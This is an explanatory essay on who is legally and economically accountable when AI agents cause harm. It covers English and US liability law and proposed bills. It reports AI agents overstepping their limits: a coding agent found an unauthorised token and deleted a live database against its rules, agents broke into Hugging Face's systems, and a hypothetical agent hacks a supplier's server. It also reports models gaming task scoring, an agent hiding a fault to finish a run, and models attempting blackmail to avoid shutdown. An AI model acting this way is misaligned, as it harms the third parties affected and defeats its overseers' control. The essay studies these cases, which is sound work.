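# Human operators and firms as the accountable parties for what AI agents do

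## Why an AI agent cannot be deterred by punishment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and call outside services, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains, so a wrong guess can directly cause damage. Fining or jailing the agent afterwards would achieve nothing. To reduce the damage, society has to threaten the people and companies that build and deploy agents.

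Those people fall into a few roles. The developer trains the model or builds the agent around it. The operator, which many laws call the deployer, puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. One firm can be both developer and operator. The supervisor is the individual assigned to watch the agent, approve its actions or answer for its output.

An accident at PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms, involved four companies. In April 2026, PocketOS had a coding agent called Cursor working on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Anysphere makes Cursor, and Anthropic makes Claude Opus 4.6, the model running inside it. PocketOS was the operator. Its founder, Jer Crane, was in effect the supervisor, because he was watching the agent in real time, according to *Confesiunea unui agent AI, după ce a șters toată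 baza de date*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays The Guardian. Railway hosted the data.

On 24 April the agent ran into a login credential mismatch. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, which happened to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that the token gave access to everything in the account and that Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard came with a 48-hour grace period. Rental firms lost sight of three months of reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their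 cars.

Railway later recovered the data. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and, more heavily, Railway's design. Online critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and Information Age quotes his reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." He also contacted lawyers, who can consider suing several companies but not the agent, because it has no legal personality.

### Pressure before the act

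Deterrence is the effect of an expected penalty on a decision before anyone takes it. The standard economic version goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, and *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) restates it: a rational actor complies when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking the rule. If *b* is the benefit, *F* the size of the penalty and *p* the chance of suffering it, the actor complies when *p* × *F* > *b*. All three are forecasts. A threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, and an actual punishment matters to later decisions mainly because it makes *p* and *F* believable. (People are messier than this. When daycare centres in a study by Gneezy and Rustichini began to fine late parents, more parents came late, because they read the fine as a price.)

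Governments long relied on the threat of punishment to control officials they could not supervise. An admiral in the Mediterranean in 1756 was weeks away from London, so nobody there could approve or stop what he did. Admiral John Byng's orders included relieving the British garrison on Minorca. In the battle off the island, his flag captain told him that he could set full sail for the French, which would show the ships stuck behind a damaged one what to do. Byng declined because he remembered that the navy had dismissed another admiral, Thomas Mathews, for doing that in 1744. The French got away, Byng withdrew to Gibraltar, and the garrison surrendered. A court martial acquitted him of cowardice but found that he had not done his utmost, an offence for which the Articles of War prescribed death, and a firing squad shot him on 14 March 1757. The execution came too late to help Minorca, but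 Mathews's dismissal had influenced Byng's decision in the middle of a battle, with no superior present. Deterrence can also lead to worse decisions, as it arguably did here.

### What an agent lacks

A threat can work like that only if the actor knows the rule, has something to lose, and keeps the same identity until the penalty falls. The penalty also has to reach the one who made the choice. Byng met all four conditions, but the PocketOS agent met only one.

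When Crane asked for an explanation, the model produced a text that the press called a confession. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes the agent's instruction never to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane says the wording matches both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The model's explanation is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since the model wrote it afterwards and on request, but it does show that the model could apply the rule to the case.

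Better foresight would not obviously make an AI agent easier to deter. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent whose task is to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide a fault in the model, and loosen it anyway because its objective rewards a finished run. Predicting the consequences does not give the agent what DeBardeleben calls "a personal future to protect". It has no career or professional standing to lose, and it cannot fear prison.

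Punishment also requires identifying the offender, which is hard with AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that what looks like a single agent is often a group of instances running on several models. They imagine a person who asks an assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and hires some cheap helper agents, and one of the many programs involved authorises a route through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, the helpers no longer exist and nobody can identify the instance that authorised the route.

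The PocketOS case is simpler, and even there it is hard to say what one would punish. The session that ran the deletion was one run of a program, Cursor is a product, and many other customers were presumably using the weights of Opus 4.6 at that moment. Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which ties an agent's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out a persistent agent with stable goals of its own. Courts need thin identity to pursue an operator, but punishing the agent itself would require thick identity, because a penalty that lands on some other AI does not deter the one that acted.

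Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off, and often they should, but DeBardeleben calls this engineering feedback and distinguishes it from a sanction. A sanction matters because it can change the future of the person who acted, and the person knows this while deciding, whereas an update changes an artifact after the event. Railway's repairs after the deletion were engineering feedback in this sense. The company extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Both changes alter what the next agent can do, but neither affected the agent that deleted the volume.

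*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses "sanctions" broadly, to include deductions from an agent's reward signal, limits on its capabilities and exclusion from a network, with heavier measures for repeat violations. For a pricing program that keeps learning from its own profits, a deduction works much like a fine because it affects the prices the program sets later. A language-model agent, however, usually runs on fixed weights. Penalties during training have already shaped its tendencies, but a new penalty can't change the weights until the next round of training.

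Such an agent can still read a threat in its instructions, but there is little evidence on whether the threat changes its behaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* notes that, before its own experiments, nobody had systematically tested whether deterrence or its rivals (respect for legitimate authority, social norms) describe how language models behave. Two results offer indirect evidence.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how often models cheated on tasks by gaming the scoring. Among the three models that cheated at all, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67% (odds ratio 0.95, p = .87). This result does not refute deterrence, because the comparison was exploratory and the threat seems to have been a source of stress rather than a penalty for cheating. It does suggest that the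 prospect of shutdown had little influence on these models. A "guardian" cue (criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence) cut cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% of episodes to 75%, but the DeepSeek and Qwen models did not respond to it.

The other result comes from a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot and can then spend tokens to punish one another. Once punishment was available, human players' final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while those of the language-model agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) fell slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on the size of the model. This may not mean the agents were indifferent to penalties, because they tended to punish the players who had contributed more, which would not encourage anyone to contribute.

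### Accountability asymmetry

Writing shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory called this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", meaning that the agent selects the action and other parties bear the consequences. A scientist who knowingly loosens a check to make a run look successful is aware that she may face consequences. When an agent does the same, people investigate, adjust the deployment and perhaps call the vendor, but none of this affected its choice at the time. DeBardeleben acknowledges that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair, but it exists before they make any particular decision.

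He objects that people treat four different mechanisms as solutions to the same problem. A model can be well aligned, or disposed by training to behave as intended, without being accountable to anyone. Holding a company liable does not necessarily make the model any less likely to act. Structural trust is his term for what a good operating setup provides, namely narrow authority and consequential actions that someone can review and reverse. The last column below shows how his scheme applies to PocketOS.

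| Mechanism | Acts on | Limit, according to DeBardeleben | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Gives the agent no stake in the outcome | Opus 4.6's training and the written rules against destructive commands |
| Accountability | A human actor | Does not carry over to a system without a person's stakes | Crane, and engineers at the vendors, whose reputations were exposed |
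| Liability | The deployer or vendor | Reaches the model only through choices about deployment | Whatever PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway may owe |
| Structural trust | The operating setup | Does not turn the model into a responsible party | The 48-hour delay, absent from the interface that the agent used |

Regulators and courts already hold the firms that make and use autopilots and medical devices accountable, rather than the devices themselves, so one might object that none of this is new. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right and says his own argument depends on it. He adds that a firm's liability has to lead to controls before the agent acts, or it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

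### Agents that fear consequences

A future system could come to value its continued operation or its reputation, and penalties might then work on it much as they work on people. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle, but replies that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about themselves and that what continuity they have usually comes from the software around the model. More importantly, he argues that building in a wish for self-preservation may make things worse, because a system with a future to protect has a reason to resist shutdown and conceal its defects. Penalties would deter such a system only if they reliably reached it and gave it no new reason to evade control, which he calls a demanding condition.

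Arbel and colleagues disagree. They argue that an agent can respond to a sanction without having feelings, as long as it has goals that the sanction sets back. They also doubt that threatening humans can ever be enough. Suppose that a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company usually cannot screen out such a person or watch every employee all day, whereas the employee could choose not to kill. They see operators as being in Wal-Mart's position, since checking each of an agent's decisions would defeat the purpose of having one. They propose letting agents run companies whose property a court could take.

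They are right about the limits of monitoring, but their evidence also supports DeBardeleben. They cite experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those models responded to a threatened loss, so perhaps they have something like a stake, but they responded by trying to remove the threat. They also expect agents that face liability to hide who was involved, and they estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. People hide their offences too, but deterrence still works because enough of them get caught. In Becker's terms, evasion lowers *p*, the probability of being caught and punished. Nobody has yet shown that *p* would stay high enough to deter agents that can multiply and disappear.

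For now, the threat of punishment has to work on people and firms. DeBardeleben writes that "who pays after failure" is a different question from what stops an action going through. It also matters whether the party that pays could have prevented the harm, and whether the threat takes effect in time. At PocketOS, the rental companies were harmed first, through missing reservations, and they had no say in what happened. Railway could have prevented the loss with a delay that it already offered on its dashboard. Crane was watching, but he had nine seconds to intervene.

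## How the law assigns an agent's act to a person or a firm

To sue over its deleted database, PocketOS would need a legal rule connecting the agent's act to the company it sues. English and American law have several such rules, most of them older than AI agents. They share the premise that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty, own property or appear as a defendant.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, started from this premise in its July 2026 statement on how English private law would treat accidental harm from AI. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden et al.), does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI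 harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that existing English law can generally handle these cases and that AI does not need a wholly new regime.

An invented example helps to test that claim. A restaurant group (the operator) runs a purchasing agent that it bought from a software company (the developer), and tells it to place Friday's fish order by 6 a.m. The supplier's ordering portal rejects the group's password. The agent breaks in through an unpatched flaw in the supplier's server and writes the order directly into the database, which corrupts other customers' orders. A day's lost sales and the repairs cost the supplier $60,000 in total. Neither the restaurant group nor the software company told the agent to break in or wanted it to.

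### The agent as its user's instrument

In law, an agent is normally a person who acts for another person, the principal, and whose agreements can bind the principal, such as a literary agent who signs a contract for a novelist. Software cannot be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same legal position as the owner of any other faulty tool.

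That position is not always bad. When a delivery van's brakes fail, the owner usually pays only if he neglected them, or if a statute or contract makes him pay regardless. Under the instrument rule, the restaurant group cannot treat the break-in as a stranger's act, but the supplier still needs another ground for making the group pay.

The rule matters more when an AI system speaks for a firm. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers,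 who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

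Lawyers cite the case far more often than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal hears small claims, its decisions do not bind any court, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning would probably also apply in England. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own. Someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, is probably not liable if it is false.

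Agents can also bind their operators to contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. If the restaurant group's agent had ordered through the portal in the normal way, the group could not have refused the fish on the ground that nobody had approved the purchase. An order forced into the database is less clearly a contract, because the supplier's system never accepted it. UETA also gives the supplier no claim for the damage to its server, since it only covers whether a contract exists.

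An earlier contract between the supplier and the group might make the group liable even if it set up the agent carefully, because many contractual duties do not depend on fault. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce expects contract to be the main way of allocating losses among firms in an AI supply chain. If the supply agreement obliges customers to use only the portal, the group has broken it, and this is probably the supplier's best claim. The other restaurants whose orders vanished have no contract with the group, so they would have to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which does not require an agreement between the parties. A contract can also put the loss on the wrong party, since some AI vendors' terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

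### Vicarious liability by analogy

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This is called vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* in the United States. Suppose a purchasing clerk, rather than an AI agent, had broken into the server to get the order in on time. The supplier would have to prove that the clerk committed a wrong and that it fell within the scope of her job, but not that the restaurant group was careless in hiring or supervising her.

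The Taskforce rejects extending vicarious liability to AI agents under English law, even though they do the work that clerks used to do. As Mishcon de Reya explains, one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable, and an AI system is neither a legal person nor liable. An employer could still be vicariously liable for a human employee who used the agent carelessly, but not if no employee did anything wrong.

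A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent may therefore avoid liability it would have had for the clerk's acts, even though the supplier suffers the same harm and the firm gets the same benefit from the work.

English law closes part of this gap with non-delegable duties, which a party must ensure are performed, whoever or whatever it uses to perform them. An employer owes its staff a safe system of work, and a hospital owes its patients safe treatment. The Taskforce thinks either would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm within the scope of the duty, even if the decision to use AI was not negligent. A restaurant group owes no such duty to its fish supplier.

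In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American employment case, the court applied agency law to automated hiring decisions, but the alleged agent was the company that supplied the software, not the software itself. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She declined to distinguish software decision-makers from human ones because doing so could gut the anti-discrimination laws.

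The agent in that ruling is Workday, the company, not its software. The legal basis is also narrow, because the federal discrimination statutes expressly extend an employer's duties to its agents, and the fish supplier has no comparable statute to invoke. Lin was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to go forward. Her May 2025 order, which let the age claim proceed as a collective action, did not decide whether they were true either. The case still matters to developers because a firm that sells automated decisions may have to answer directly to the people those decisions affect, even though its customer gave the instruction.

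### Negligence

Without a contract, most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims. The supplier would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. It could bring this claim against the restaurant group, the software company or both.

American courts sometimes judge care with a test named after Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose that confining the agent's network access to the portal would have cost the group $300 and that the agent had a 1% chance of doing this damage over the year. The expected loss is 0.01 × $60,000 = $600, so leaving out the restriction was negligent. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $60, and leaving it out was reasonable. But nobody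 can say which probability is right. Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that victims know much less about a system's performance than the firms that build and use it, and that judges often lack the technical expertise to assess it.

An operator would first argue that the agent's act was unforeseeable. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It contrasts this with deliberate misuse by an outsider. A knife manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people, but it is not generally liable for the stabbings, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI agent's decision resembles a human one in some ways, but the Taskforce treats it differently because there is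 no human decision-maker to blame.

A lot depends on the words "of the kind". The supplier would lose if it had to show that the group could foresee this particular exploit, but it has a decent case if it only had to show that blocked agents sometimes look for another way in. Recent incidents have strengthened that case. The PocketOS agent had already found its own way past a login problem, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies the Taskforce's principles to the Hugging Face incident and expresses doubt that courts would accept "the AI did it" as an answer. An AI developer would struggle to plead ignorance of such events, though a restaurant owner might still plausibly do so.

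California has gone further by statute. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So the restaurant group could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable restaurant would have expected a purchasing agent to attack a server. Courts will have to separate these two arguments, which rely on much of the same evidence. The supplier still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

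Causation can also be hard to prove. The supplier must normally show that it would more likely than not have avoided the loss if the defendant had been careful. If a tighter permission would have had only a 40% chance of stopping the agent, because the agent might have found another route, the supplier would normally recover nothing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, which multiplies the damages by the probability, so the supplier would recover $24,000. Under English law, when several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, the claimant may need to prove only that each made a material contribution to the damage. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" against applying this rule to AI.

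The supplier's negligence claim could also fail because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. They disagree on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The supplier's unpatched server will also count against it. In England this would reduce the damages without eliminating them, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains, but a few US states still bar claimants who were even slightly at fault.

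### Product liability

Product liability law covers harm from defective products, and for an AI agent it points towards the software company, as the supplier. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care, so its incentives differ from those under negligence. American law applies true strict liability mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor in one car out of thousands. For a defective design, the claimant generally has to show that the producer could reasonably have made the product safer, which closely resembles a negligence test.

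Flaws in AI agents are mostly design defects. Herbosch notes that harmful outputs usually come from training, which affects every copy of the model, and not from a flaw in one copy. The supplier would therefore need to show that the software company could have built an agent that stopped at the rejected password and asked for help, without making it much less useful. A rival product that behaves this way would be good evidence. Herbosch proposes changing the law so that courts treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

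Producers also have a duty to warn users. A warning that the agent may try to get around access controls would help the restaurant group decide what permissions to give it. The warning would do little for the supplier, which never bought the agent and may not know that its customer uses one.

In England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce thinks it will apply to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. Otherwise, if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the supplier bears its own loss. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, is reviewing these rules.

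The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after sale if the product remains under its control, for example through updates. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules address the problems that make negligence claims against AI developers hard.

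They still do not help the fish supplier, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. A family whose photographs an agent deleted might have a claim. A company with a corrupted order book has to rely on national contract and tort law instead. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, partly through a presumption of causation, but it dropped the proposal.

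### Consumer protection and Ferguson's position

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against firms without proving that they intended harm. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. To show unfairness, the agency must prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It might allege deception if a developer advertised its agent as unable to leave an approved set of websites when the agent could.

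FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson set out how he would apply this to agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls it the clearest message on the subject from any official in the Trump administration. Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws and that the FTC should enforce the ones it has. He objects to describing agents as if they were people because he sees this as a way for companies to escape liability for results they caused. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

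The comparison works well for an agent that follows instructions, but it is less convincing for the fish order, where the tool did something nobody told it to do. To hold the restaurant group responsible, Ferguson would have to rely on an earlier choice, such as running the agent with open network access or failing to monitor it. His remark that "audit trails tell the real story" fits that approach. Zweifel-Keegan infers that firms will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were in force.

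Ferguson has been more lenient towards developers before. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool customers could use to produce fake reviews, and the agency later vacated the order while he was chairman. This is compatible with his recent remarks, because Rytr's case was about what customers might do with a tool, whereas the remarks are about what a company's own agents do. The Taskforce draws a similar distinction between misuse and autonomous acts.

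The FTC can investigate on its own initiative, and it is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. The supplier could complain to the agency, which might investigate if the break-in exposed many customers' data, but probably not if the only harm was a ruined fish order.

### Computer crime and the missing state of mind

If the clerk had broken into the server, she could have gone to prison. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The agent is not a person, and although the restaurant group is a legal person, neither it nor the software company intended the access. The Act also allows victims to bring civil claims, but only for violations of the same provisions, so the supplier would also have to show that a person intended the access. Paul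 Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed before a Senate subcommittee in late September 2026 that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but he testified that neither the civil nor the criminal side of hacking law is well equipped to extend liability to those creators.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

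*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a similar case, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. English law can convict someone who encourages or assists another person's crime, but only if he intended to do so and knew the facts that made the act criminal. A user who asked for fish meets neither condition. The agent could also have paid a freelancer on Upwork to log in with a password it had found, and told him that the supplier had approved. The freelancer would lack criminal intent too, so a crime could involve people at every stage without any of them being guilty. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for commonly known risks, with separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. For developers, he proposes corporate governance duties and strict liability offences for public harm.

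This gap is narrower than Weil's quote suggests. An operator who tells an agent to hack a competitor has the required intent and is using the agent as a tool. American courts also sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. That might cover an operator who saw its agent break into one server and then avoided finding out about the next. In the ordinary accidental case, a claim in contract or negligence may still be possible even if there was no crime. The Taskforce's confidence about English law concerns such private claims, so it does not contradict Ohm's testimony about hacking statutes.

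The remaining cases resemble the fish order with one or two facts changed. Private law may also fail if the victim has no contract with the operator, the loss is purely financial, or nobody could have foreseen the break-in. If it does, Weil is right, and the victim alone bears the loss.

### Proposals in Congress

American legislators have proposed several ways to close the gap. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals specifically with hacking. A few days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

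| Proposal | When the developer is liable | When the operator is liable | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | For careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty; strictly, for an unreasonably dangerous defect | If it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or if the developer cannot be made to pay | Introduced 29 September 2025; referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
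| AI Agent Accountability Act | If it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | If it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | For harm, even if it took reasonable care | Not the draft's main target | Draft, October 2026 |

None of these was law in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress had not passed any federal AI law and would not sit again until after the midterm elections. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what the Hawley-Murphy bill would do if it passed.

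The Hawley-Murphy bill would address the state-of-mind problem by no longer requiring that anyone intended the break-in. A software company could face both civil and criminal liability if it sold a purchasing agent built on a model with known hacking skills and did not restrict them. The restaurant group's liability is harder to predict. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", but MeriTalk's later account of the bill applies the word "recklessly" to the damage that the agent causes. These tests differ because the group may have set up the agent sensibly, and the agent may still have done something that would be reckless in a person. If courts asked about the agent's conduct, they would have to judge the recklessness of something that, on the shared premise,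 has no legal state of mind.

The supplier's claim against the software company would be simplest under the draft CLAIM Act, because the company could not defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care.

The AI LEAD Act defines a system's "design" to include unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in it, so the software company could not argue that the break-in lay outside its design because nobody had planned it. To prove a defective design, the supplier would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, but a court could infer a defect from the incident itself if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from one. The restaurant group would leave the case early, because a court would have to dismiss an operator that had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system, provided that the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer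 was insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the group could have to pay as much as the developer would have owed.

A drafting inconsistency could still defeat the supplier's claim. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a company, and its headings refer to harm to businesses. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

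### Whether the developer or the operator should answer first

Herbosch gives the main economic argument for holding the developer liable first. The developer chooses the training data, the model design and the safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and it can spread the cost over all its customers through the price. AI systems are also opaque, so hardly anybody else can find or fix a defect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view, telling Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

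The argument for holding the operator liable is that it knows what the agent is for. The restaurant group chose the task, the deadline and the systems the agent could reach. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers cannot foresee every such arrangement. The Taskforce therefore expects liability to fall more readily on careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications than on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. On that view, the maker of the purchasing agent would be more likely to be liable than a laboratory that only supplied the underlying model.

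Herbosch accepts part of this. He sees little sense in blaming only the developer for the consequences when a doctor uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate. In his view, a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision. He also worries that heavy liability for developers could keep useful but imperfect tools off the market, particularly when later improvements would benefit people who are not paying for the early versions.

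On that principle, the restaurant group probably should not be the first party held responsible. It has no engineers, and it bought a product to order food. The software company could have made the agent stop after a rejected password, for every customer at once. A bank that connects an agent to its payment systems, ignores the developer's warnings and leaves the administrator's keys within reach has a much weaker defense, because it understood the risk and could easily have reduced it.

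The AI LEAD Act would handle the restaurant case well and the bank case badly. It defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function, design or use that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Granting an agent too many permissions would often not meet that definition, and carelessness is not intentional misuse, so the bank might escape liability as long as the developer could pay. The Hawley-Murphy bill allows both parties to be held liable, which seems the better approach for agents, but it covers only hacking. It would not apply to an agent that wires money to the wrong account without breaking into anything.

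Both bills also assume that someone can identify the developer whose agent did the damage. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that this assumption fails when agents delegate to one another. Suppose the purchasing agent had passed the login problem to a troubleshooting agent from a second company, which called a scanning tool from a third, and no human chose that combination. Product liability has rules for manufacturers who assemble parts from others, but those rules assume that somebody selected the parts in advance. AB 316 stops each of the three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not specify how a court should divide the $60,000 among them.

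Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a verifiable identity for each agent and a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Legislators could then presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless it proves otherwise. The fish supplier would then start with the maker of the purchasing agent, which would have the records and a strong reason to produce them.

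## How a penalty on a firm changes what it does before an agent acts

A freight company might want an agent to book unloading slots on several ports' computer systems for a year. If the agent corrupted a port's schedule, the port and its other customers would lose a total of $10m. The company could restrict the agent's account or make it stop after a rejected request, but those safeguards cost money and the losses would fall on other people. Economists have a standard model of how the threat of a penalty affects such a decision.

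### The expected penalty

Half of the model is the comparison between an offender's gain and the expected penalty, which Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), stated in terms of expected utility. If the offence brings in *Y*, the fine is *f* and the chance of conviction is *p*, the offender's expected utility is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* is the satisfaction he gets from a sum of money. For a person who is indifferent to risk, satisfaction rises in step with money, and the expression reduces to *Y* − *p* × *f*. A 50% chance of a $20m fine then deters him exactly as much as a 25% chance of a $40m fine.

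Becker saw that governments are tempted to save on enforcement by raising fines. Catching offenders takes police and judges, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and impose enormous fines. But offenders may not be risk-neutral. In the American felony figures Becker cites, the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment, which in his model means that offenders like risk. A huge but very unlikely penalty would do little to deter managers who also like risk.

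Nobody at the freight company intends an accident, so its choice is about how much care to take. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, treats care as something an injurer buys. More of it lowers the expected losses, but each further dollar achieves less. He assumed that a liable injurer always pays. If Becker's chance of getting away with it is added, the firm chooses its spending on safeguards, *x*, to minimise

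*x* + *q* × *p*(*x*) × *S*

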